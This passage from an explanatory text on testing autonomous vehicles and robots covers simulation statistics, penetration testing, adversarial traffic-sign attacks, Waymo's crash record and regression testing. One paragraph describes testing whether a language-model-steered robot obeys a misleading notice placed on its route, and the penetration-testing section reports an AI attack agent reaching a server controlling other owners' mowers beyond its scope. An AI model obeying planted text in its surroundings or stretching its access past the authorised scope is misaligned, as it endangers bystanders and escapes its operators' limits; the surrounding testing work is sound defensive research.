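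*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail how the researchers match simulated crashes to real ones. Each simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which leads to dangerous cut-ins, drivers running red lights and conflicts at roundabouts. The researchers adjust how often each kind of human error occurs and rerun the simulation until the mix of crashes resembles the real one.

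*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. This match is weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy than it looks, because the method adjusts the errors to fit real crashes. The simulation also covers a small test site, while the real figure is for the whole state. Predicting the crash rate of a place not used for the adjustment would be a better check.

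Liu and colleagues then tested the current version of Autoware in about 3,500 simulated laps and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The software received the true positions of all objects, so this figure excludes crashes caused by perception errors. They acknowledge that their simulation still differs from reality mainly in sensor realism and in human behaviour over long periods.

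Autoware crashed so often that importance sampling was hardly necessary. At that rate, about 33,000 miles of plain simulation would produce 100 crashes, enough to estimate the crash rate with an error of about 10%. Importance sampling is most valuable for systems that crash about as rarely as people do, but checking it against plain sampling also takes the most computing time for those systems.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

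Often the tester only wants to show that the failure rate is below some limit. The choice of formula then matters a lot. For example, the limit might be 1 failure in 1,000 runs, with a confidence level of 95% and no failed runs.

Corso and colleagues print a version of Hoeffding's inequality for this purpose:

Pr[P_fail ≥ p₀] ≤ 2e^(−2Np₀²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and p₀ to 0.001 gives N = ln(40)/(2 × 0.001²), or about 1.8 million runs. The exact binomial formula, (1 − p₀)ᴺ = 0.05, requires about 3,000 runs. The same formula gives the limits for clean track runs.

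Both calculations are valid, but Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs because it holds for any results between 0 and 1, including ones that vary far more than pass-or-fail results do when nearly every run passes. The gap widens as the limit p₀ gets stricter, because the number of runs grows with 1/p₀² under Hoeffding's inequality and with 1/p₀ under the other calculation.

| Limit to show | Hoeffding, as printed | Exact binomial |
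|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18,400 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18 billion | 300,000 |

A team that relied on the printed inequality could wrongly conclude that it could not support a claim. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats every failure rate as equally likely gives almost the same answer as the exact formula. If the tester plans to allow one failure, the exact requirement for a limit of 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700 runs.

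The two formulas put an upper limit on the probability of seeing no failures if the true failure rate is p₀. Only the Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the rate is above p₀, although the printed notation suggests that the two formulas do too.

The binomial formula works only when scenarios occur at their natural frequencies, so testers can't apply it to weighted runs. Weighted runs need their own guarantees, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes one for a limited number of samples.

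"95% confidence" does not always refer to a calculation like this. Liu and colleagues also tested Autoware's basic skills separately, using 36 cut-in cases for a target confidence of 95%, and Autoware passed them all. Passing 36 random cases would rule out only failure rates above 8%, but the researchers spread theirs across different speeds and distances, and their confidence figure depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones.

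## Penetration testing: looking for failures an attacker could cause

A crash-rate estimate depends on how often each disturbance happens in ordinary traffic, where hardly anyone is trying to cause a crash. An attacker can choose the one disturbance in a million that causes a crash and repeat it every day. Penetration testers, with the owner's permission, try to find such disturbances before attackers do.

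A penetration tester works toward a specific goal, such as unlocking a car or stopping a robot, while a fuzzer changes inputs partly at random. The tester also has a deadline and a list of things that are off limits. They look for the easiest route to the goal, which often combines several small weaknesses. For example, a password left inside a phone app and a server that accepts it might each pass a safety test, but together they can let a stranger in. The tester can also use fuzzing on the messages between modules.

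### From permission to retest

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* cites a general standard with seven phases, from the agreement before the test to the final report. *A Process to Facilitate Automated Automotive Cybersecurity Testing* (2021) describes a version for cars, which starts by defining the item to be tested and analysing the threats to it. The order of work is similar for other machines, such as delivery robots.

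The company first gives written permission and sets the scope. It might give the testers two weeks to attack three robots in a closed yard and a copy of its server, but forbid them to touch customers' robots. The next step is a threat model, which lists who might attack, what they want and what they can do. A thief wants one parcel and can stand beside the robot, while an extortionist wants to stop the whole fleet and works over the internet.

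The testers then map the entry points, including radio links, the phone app, the update channel, service sockets, cameras and microphones. They try the easiest routes first, and each success may open new ones. If an attack could make the robot move, the testers might lift its wheels off the ground.

The report should describe each successful attack, the effort it took and the harm it could do. It should also list what the testers tried without success and what they had no time to try, because a report of no successful attacks is hard to interpret without that list. After the engineers repair the system, the testers repeat the attacks with variations, since a repair may block only the exact attack reported.

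*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) compares an AI agent's attacks on robots before and after they were given a system that detects and blocks intruders. The agent completed 79% of its attack objectives on an unprotected humanoid robot and 14% once the robot was protected. On a robot lawnmower, its success rate fell from 75% to 8%. Alias Robotics makes both the defence and the attacking agent. The same agent attacked both times, and an attacker who studied the defence first might do better.

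### How much to tell the testers

Black-box testers start with only what an outsider could find out. Their tests show how far an outsider can get in the time available, but the testers may spend half of a two-week contract learning things the manufacturer could have told them at the start. Real attackers may have months, or help from a former employee.

White-box testers get the code, the network diagrams and sometimes the keys. They will probably find more flaws per day, but their results are weaker evidence of how hard those flaws are to find from outside. A grey-box tester might get a customer account and a network diagram.

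When a manufacturer wants to repair flaws, it is usually better to give testers more information about the system, because skilled testers' time is scarce. *Towards a New Configurable and Practical Remote Automotive Security Testing Platform* (2024) reports that qualified automotive testers are hard to find, and that fully remote penetration tests are unrealistic for most automotive uses and difficult to repeat. Black-box tests make more sense when the company wants to know whether its own staff would notice an intruder.

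### Going around the AI

An attacker can target the AI's perception and decisions, or the ordinary computer systems around it, including the radio links, update channels, internal networks and company servers. An attacker who can already send commands to the motors has little reason to fool the camera.

Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers* describes how two researchers broke into the servers of two carmakers in early 2026. They could unlock the doors and start the engines of the companies' connected cars in several parts of the world. The attack didn't involve the cars' perception. The companies have since fixed the flaws.

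In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent and a human operator to test three commercial robots. The agent started with only each product's name.

| Robot | Flaws found | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lawnmower | 9 | Someone sends commands to any of 267 connected mowers |
| Powered exoskeleton | 12 | Someone nearby sends motor commands while a person is wearing it |
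| Window cleaner | 17 | Someone nearby switches off the suction that holds it to the glass |

Many of the worst flaws were basic, such as devices that accepted commands without a login and passwords shared across a whole fleet. The evidence isn't equally strong for all 38 flaws, because the researchers found two of the exoskeleton flaws by reading code and had no working attack for them. They also rated the severity themselves. Being able to send a motor command doesn't show that the machine would injure its wearer. To find that out, testers would have to check the limits that the motors and their controllers impose.

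The mower test shows why scope matters. The agent started with one machine and reached a server that controlled other people's mowers. The owner of a single mower can't authorize tests of that server, and human operators intervened when tests reached the manufacturers' cloud systems. Reporting the flaws was also difficult, because the exoskeleton's maker replied that it wasn't accepting outside security research.

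### Stickers on traffic signs

Researchers attack a car's sign recognition by printing a pattern that makes a network miss a real sign or detect one that isn't there. They usually design the pattern using their own networks, because they can't inspect the car's. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success against a commercial system, but it was unclear how many other cars such attacks would work on.

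Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs from recognition systems, designed each on two networks, and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph signs. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove each car past each sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in bright sun. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard didn't show the sign when the driver needed it.

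| Attack | Success on unfamiliar networks, original papers | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The average success rate fell from 51.6% in the laboratory to 6.7% on the cars. The attack that was strongest in the laboratory failed on every car, so the laboratory ranking did not help predict which attacks would work.

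The average is also a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker doesn't choose attacks at random. Both successful attacks involved stop signs and the same car, and both worked in all three runs. Anyone who wanted to fool that car would use one of those two patterns.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues found that the low success rate was probably due to cars storing the signs they detect. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work every time the car could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once.

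Suppose a car has five chances to detect a sign, and an attack has an independent 50% chance of working each time. The attack hides a real sign only if it works all five times (0.5⁵, or about 3%), but it makes the car accept a fake sign if it works at least once (1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%). The usual laboratory measure, the average success rate over camera images, is 50% for both.

When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some earlier hiding attacks fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network. Attacks that faked signs were two to five times as successful as attacks that hid them. The researchers didn't try fake signs on the four cars, so the low success rate on real products doesn't cover what may be the easier attack.

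But memory can't be the whole explanation. All six attacks on stop-sign recognition failed against the one car without memory, and the only car that any of them fooled had it.

The slow speed may have made the cars look safer than they are, because it gave them much more time to detect each sign. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. Three runs per combination are also very few, since three failed attacks rule out only success rates above 63%. Wang and colleagues are too confident when they argue that a few more runs would be unlikely to change the results because no combination gave mixed results.

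They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. "At least" isn't justified, because the estimate includes every car sold by five brands and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

### False sensor returns and misleading text

Other attacks target the sensors directly, for instance by dazzling a camera or sending false signals to a radar or lidar. Roberts and colleagues made Autoware stop by inserting false points into the lidar data. A roadside attacker would instead have to produce the points physically, in the right place, while the car was moving. Only a test with the real sensor can show how hard this is.

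Adding a second type of sensor does not fully protect a car from an attacker who can fool only one of the two. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, the attacker can make it stop when nothing is there. If it brakes only when both sensors agree, the attacker can hide a real obstacle. Testers should therefore try both kinds of attack on the complete system.

Robots steered by language models may also treat text in their surroundings as instructions. A tester could give a robot a task, place a misleading notice on its route, and then repeat the run with a harmless notice of the same size in the same position. Without that comparison, the tester can't tell whether the robot followed the words or just reacted to an unfamiliar object. The tester should also record what the robot does as well as what the model writes, since a separate speed or force limit may prevent harm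 even after the model has accepted the false instruction.

### What AI agents add

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes agents that map entry points, write and run attacks, read the results and change their plans without human help. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports that agents with no prior knowledge of their targets had success rates of up to 69.3% on 300 servers. The test was controlled and did not include vehicles or robots.

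The study of three robots is more relevant. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that their agent took about 7 hours to do work that would have taken experts an estimated 33. In the abstract they write "months", which is hard to reconcile with 33 hours, and they acknowledge that the times aren't controlled measurements. Some of them work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent.

The only real human comparison was with an outside team, which got similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours. If the agent spent a third of its 7 hours on that robot, it was about twice as fast, a useful gain but much smaller than the headline claim. The agent also requires less expertise, which may matter more than its speed, for attackers as well as manufacturers.

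Agents can also search for flaws in code. Petrovic, Jeddou and Ben Fraj (2026), in *CyberLLM*, planted 47 flaws in nine pieces of vehicle control software. Fixed rules found 34% of them, and adding a language model raised this to about 70%, with no false alarms on the clean samples. Planting flaws lets researchers count how many a tester misses (about 14 here), which they can't do in an ordinary penetration test. However, real flaws may be harder to spot than planted ones.

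OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, reports that an AI pipeline found 948 flaws in Linux for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. These flaws let someone who already has limited access to a machine gain more, so a remote attacker would still need another way into a Linux device such as the lawnmower in the robot study.

False reports can use up much of the time that agents save. In *ARIA* (2026), a team of agents testing the ordinary functions of car infotainment systems had a false positive rate of 52.6% on its first pass. A single agent's rate was 72.0%, because it more often reported its own trouble navigating the menus as a fault. Security findings should be easier to check, since a person can repeat the attack and see whether it works.

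In 2019, Ebert and Weyrich gave penetration testing a plus for efficiency. That rating was generous at the time because penetration testing relied on scarce specialists, but AI agents are making the rating more accurate.

### What the rules require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the United Nations' cybersecurity rules for vehicle approval. A manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system, and the certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must also assess the risks to each vehicle type, including those from listed threats such as tampered updates, false messages, attacks through company servers and interference with sensors.

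The manufacturer must carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures before approval. The approval authority or its technical service must also test a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer. It tests a sample of the measures, focusing on risks that the risk assessment rated as high. This saves effort, but the tests are less likely to cover a risk that the manufacturer underrated. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work.

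These testing requirements don't specify a method or a minimum effort. It is also debatable how far they cover stickers on traffic signs. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker doesn't touch any component of the car. But manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, and a pattern designed to fool the car's software could easily count as one.

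The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval. Manufacturers must pass security requirements on to suppliers whose parts could create a risk, which would include a company that supplies the driving software.

ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard, describes the engineering work in more detail. According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), engineers must work out the possible attack paths for each threat, and the standard recommends a cybersecurity case, the security counterpart of a safety case. Common ways to check a design against the standard include penetration testing, fuzzing and searches for known weaknesses. But the standard doesn't prescribe particular technical methods or set requirements specific to autonomous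 vehicles, so manufacturers have to decide for themselves how thoroughly to attack the AI.

### What a clean report is worth

Hacking contests show how much the result of a penetration test depends on the team. In *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, Childs (2026) reports that researchers found 76 new flaws in three days in products such as infotainment units and car chargers. One team failed to break into a Kenwood infotainment unit on the first day, but four other teams broke into it on the third. A manufacturer that had hired only the first team would have received a report listing no flaws, although the product had several serious ones.

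Briefly's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* describes a similar case, in which a team ran out of time on a charger that two other teams broke into the next day. The comparison is less exact because the first team was attempting an extra task.

The formula for clean test runs doesn't help here because it assumes that future runs resemble past ones, and the next attacker may try something new. A clean report shows that these particular testers couldn't cause a failure with the access and time they had.

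Hiring two teams that work separately gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain unfound. Suppose the first team finds 10 flaws and the second finds 8, including 4 of the first team's 10. The second team has then found 40% of what the first team found. If it also found 40% of all flaws, its 8 flaws mean there are 20 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. At the contest, seven of the 13 successful entries on the last day relied at least partly on a flaw that was already known or that another contestant had used.

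Attack success rates don't give an accident rate. The expected number of crashes is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that an attempt works and the chance that a successful attack causes a crash. Wang and colleagues measured only the chance that an attempt works, judged by whether a sign appeared on the dashboard. Even when an attack succeeds by that measure, a driver who sees the stop sign may still brake.

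Past traffic data can't show how many attacks to expect, because the number can jump overnight when someone publishes a method. Attacks also differ in how many cars they can reach. A sticker that works every time affects the cars at one junction, while a remote attack that works 1% of the time would succeed on 1,000 cars if sent to 100,000. A manufacturer deciding what to repair first should therefore consider how much effort an attack takes, how much harm it could do and how many machines it could reach at once.

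## Trials in the real world

Simulations, track tests and penetration tests mostly produce situations that somebody has thought of or modelled. Ordinary traffic also produces situations that nobody anticipated, but a failure there can kill someone, so developers usually give the system more responsibility in stages.

### From shadow mode to driverless service

In shadow mode, a person drives while the software receives live sensor data and computes what it would do, without controlling the car. Engineers review the moments when the software and the driver differed. If the software would have braked hard on an empty road, it probably detected something that wasn't there. The problem is more serious if the driver braked for a cyclist and the software wouldn't have. Shadow mode adds little risk, and a manufacturer can collect such data from any car with the right sensors.

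Shadow mode is open-loop testing, because the system's decisions don't affect what happens next. Suppose the software steers half a degree too far left. At 20 m/s, the car would drift about 17 centimetres a second and be almost a metre off course after five seconds. In shadow mode, the driver keeps the car in its lane, so engineers see a small, steady error. They can't tell whether the software would have corrected it, or whether other drivers would have let the system merge.

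In supervised driving, the system controls the car and a trained operator can take over. The system's mistakes now have consequences, but the operator prevents many of the worst ones. Kalra and Paddock (2016) explain in *Driving to Safety* that developers study each takeover to work out whether the car would have crashed. If they use a simulator for this, its errors carry over into the answer. Takeovers per mile are a poor measure of safety because nervous operators take over more often and easy roads require fewer takeovers.

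Operators also make mistakes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in Atlanta in which the operator of a May Mobility vehicle fell asleep with one hand on the steering wheel. The hand stopped the car from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant.

Driverless service tests the whole system, including the passengers and the staff who help the car remotely. In November 2025, a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes when it should have moved. Two years earlier, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise stopped on top of a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It should have stayed there, but it pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. Supervised driving is unlikely to expose such mistakes, because an operator would probably have stepped in.

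In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) recommended starting with low-risk pilot studies in limited conditions and allowing more vehicles once those went well. Waymo has grown gradually in this sense. Its cars drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024.

### How many miles it takes

Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. The formula for clean track runs also works here, with miles instead of runs:

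(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Good systems can easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, a fleet 20% safer has a 9% chance, and a fleet five times as safe has a 55% chance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

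Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. Over 275 million miles, the human fatality rate gives about 3 deaths and a 20% lower rate gives 2.4, which are too close to tell apart. Over 11.3 billion miles, the counts are about 124 and 99. That difference of 25 is large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at 95% confidence, because a count of 99 typically varies by only about 10 through chance. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance needed, and detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

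| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a fleet 20% safer than people is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't demonstrate safety in this way before releasing their cars. They also pointed out that the benchmark for safety changes over time, since the American death rate had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

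Fleets are now much larger. Waymo's total rose from about 170 million driverless miles at the end of 2025 to 271 million six months later. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and 11.3 billion would still take 56 years. But these miles come from a commercial service, so they can show whether releasing the cars was a good decision only after the release.

### The record in 2026

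Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77, which works out to about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, which implies about 3 instead of 58.

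The improvement varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted, but 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 predicted. In many of the rear-end crashes, the other driver was probably at fault. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

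IIHS, the insurers' research group, published its own analysis in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). In about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, it counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere between 60% and 75%.

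In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate. This difference is almost meaningless, because Waymo had only two crashes there in roughly 560,000 miles. With one crash fewer, its rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

### Counting crashes fairly

Waymo must report even very minor crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, whereas human drivers often don't report theirs to anyone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study included 372 driverless incidents that Waymo reported. Dividing these by 50 million miles gives 7.4 incidents per million miles, which would make Waymo's rate look almost twice as high as that of human drivers.

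The three IIHS researchers removed the minor incidents by reading the descriptions and judging which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. These judgments are subjective, but small errors wouldn't change the conclusion, because the researchers counted 64 of the 372 incidents and Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 belonged in the count.

A systematic bias is harder to rule out, because the operators write the descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read such descriptions from several companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model reached that conclusion in only 7. The descriptions could also mislead human readers about who hit whom. Towing is a bad measure of severity. In Jang's data, the automated car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes,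 while the other party's vehicle needed towing in 159. This is probably because operators also collect cars that are barely damaged but can't restart by themselves.

Waymo avoids some of these problems by concentrating on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. It raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. The reduction would still be about 74% without this adjustment, which can reasonably be questioned because it applies a national estimate to five particular areas.

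The comparison also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that crashes once in 100 miles has done as well as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

### Which roads and which drivers

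The choice of roads makes a bigger difference. The table shows injury crashes per million miles in the two analyses.

| Area | Waymo's analysis: Waymo | Waymo's analysis: humans | IIHS: Waymo | IIHS: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported injuries explains almost all of the difference between the two human rates. In San Francisco, it raises IIHS's figure only to about 1.9, and Waymo's human rate is still 3.6 times as high. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location, because IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

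Waymo's method is better in principle, because a taxi that works downtown shouldn't be compared with drivers in quiet suburbs. But it makes the 90% reduction Waymo reports for San Francisco depend heavily on the weighting. With a human rate of 1.9, the reduction would be about 64%, so the existence of a reduction is much more certain than its size.

Both analyses leave out freeways, and neither adjusts for time of day. IIHS found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. IIHS had no mileage data by speed limit, so it couldn't tell how much of the difference came from Waymo driving more on slow streets. Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

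Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe", but consider it a legitimate comparison with how people drive. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. This is a fair answer about the data, but it doesn't settle what the standard should be. Careful drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match Waymo's reported rate.

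Some of the benefit may come from newer cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, notes that Waymo had only two such claims, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS study, 31 had nobody inside. Across several companies, Jang found that people were injured in 28% of crashes of driverless cars and 66% of crashes of human-driven cars, and that empty cars explained about 42% of this gap. Waymo's best reply is that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated also fell by 82%. Empty seats can't explain that drop, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

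### Deaths are still too rare to judge

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

At least two people died in crashes involving driverless Waymos during those miles. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, describes a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a speeding Tesla hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another car then hit him. A third person died after the count ended. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man in August 2026 and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

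Two deaths compared with three is no evidence of an improvement, because two or fewer would occur about 42% of the time if Waymo's true rate were the same as the human one. But this comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo, because a fatal crash often involves several vehicles. IIHS's data contain 4,895 drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, about six involvements would be expected over Waymo's distance, and two or fewer would occur about 6% of the time. This suggests that Waymo may be safer, but the evidence falls short of the usual standard, and one more fatal crash would weaken it considerably.

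### What the mileage hides

Waymo's 271 million miles combine driving by many software versions. If the newest version had driven the last 10 million miles with twice the usual rate of injury crashes, it would have added about 7 extra crashes to a total of 180, and the overall reduction would still round to 82%. Waymo says that combining versions is normal in vehicle safety research and that it evaluates each release separately. Although the combined figure is good evidence about the service so far, it is weak evidence about the software passengers will use next month.

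The miles are also concentrated in a few places. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 89% of them, and none of Waymo's five areas gets much snow. Engineers would learn little about how the cars handle a blizzard in Boston from more miles on the same sunny streets.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. In October 2025, for example, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash was excluded. The company's reason for the rule is that police data don't count untouched vehicles either. That makes the rule consistent, but it still favours a car that stops in dangerous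 places more often than people do.

Many harms don't involve a crash. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had driven past stopped school buses, where children may be crossing. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, a fleet could pass hundreds of buses before crash statistics showed a problem. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Andrew Hawkins, 2026) reports that more incidents followed the recall and that a Waymo blocked an ambulance. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Joshua Hawkins, 2026) notes that software fixes haven't always worked.

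A badly chosen stop can also be dangerous without causing a crash. Understanding AI cites a passenger in Miami whose Waymo braked abruptly at the edge of its service area in March 2026 and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes, until it could be towed. Several cars had to swerve around it, but none crashed, so even a complete crash count would have missed the incident. Regulators also need records of near misses, traffic violations and blocked emergency vehicles.

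The formula behind the 275-million-mile figure also assumes that crashes are independent, which is not always true. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan at about the same time, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A shared fault like this can go unnoticed for millions of miles and then affect every car at once.

Regulators don't wait for a statistical result to investigate when a child is hurt. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation covering about 3,067 vehicles after one Waymo struck a child near a school in January. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 mph, faster than a human could have. Even if the car reacted well, a careful driver might have been going more slowly beside a school at drop-off time.

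### Combining miles with earlier evidence

A company entering a new city has no local record, but insurers still have to set a price. Jang's model uses the company's miles from elsewhere. It gives each city's own record a weight between 0 and 1 and takes the rest of the estimate from other cities and software versions. In tests with 116 million Waymo miles, the weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46. If the crash rate is 1 per million miles in a city's own record and 0.5 in the others, a weight of 0.46 gives an estimate of about 0.69. The model assumes that the cities are similar, so the estimate is less reliable when they differ.

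Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, makes use of evidence from before the trial. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify all those probabilities for a new car, so in the conservative method the tester makes only one claim, such as "we are 90% sure that the death rate is at most a tenth of the rate for human drivers". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that claim gives the least favourable answer.

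If the fleet drives n miles without a death, the confidence that its death rate is no higher than p is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Here p is the human rate, ε is the lower rate in the tester's claim, and θ is the tester's confidence in that claim before the trial. The least favourable prior puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a rate barely above p, because a bad car is hardest to detect when it is only slightly worse than a human driver.

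| Confidence beforehand that the car is ten times as safe as people | Death-free miles for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

Strong earlier evidence can replace most of the driving, but if that evidence is weak, the tester needs more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

Deaths make the method harder to use. Under the least favourable prior, the car could then be either almost perfect or slightly worse than a human, and a death would nearly rule out the first option, so testers have to add a limit on how safe the car could possibly be. The result also depends heavily on the benchmark. Suppose the car is either exactly ten times as safe as people or just as dangerous, and the tester is 90% sure that it is safer. Two deaths in 271 million miles lower that confidence to 56% if three deaths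 would be expected at the human rate, but raise it to 95% if six would be expected.

The tester has to justify the 90% starting confidence with evidence other than the trial miles, usually simulations, track tests and experience with earlier versions. If those simulations left out low sun and only 50% was justified, a tester who stopped after 76 million clean miles would believe the confidence was 95% when it was only 68%.

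## Choosing what to retest after a change

Test results describe only the version of the software that was tested, and manufacturers keep releasing new versions, often over the air. An update can break something that used to work, which engineers call a regression. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Jeep update that made vehicles lose drive power. Regression testing checks whether things that worked before a change still work after it.

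### Why old passes don't carry over

In ordinary software, a programmer who changes the parking function can often show that the motorway code never uses it. Most of a neural network's outputs depend on the same weights, so retraining it on cyclists at night could change how it classifies a stop sign at noon. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) concludes that traditional regression testing is infeasible for large networks, partly because nobody can split them into separate functions.

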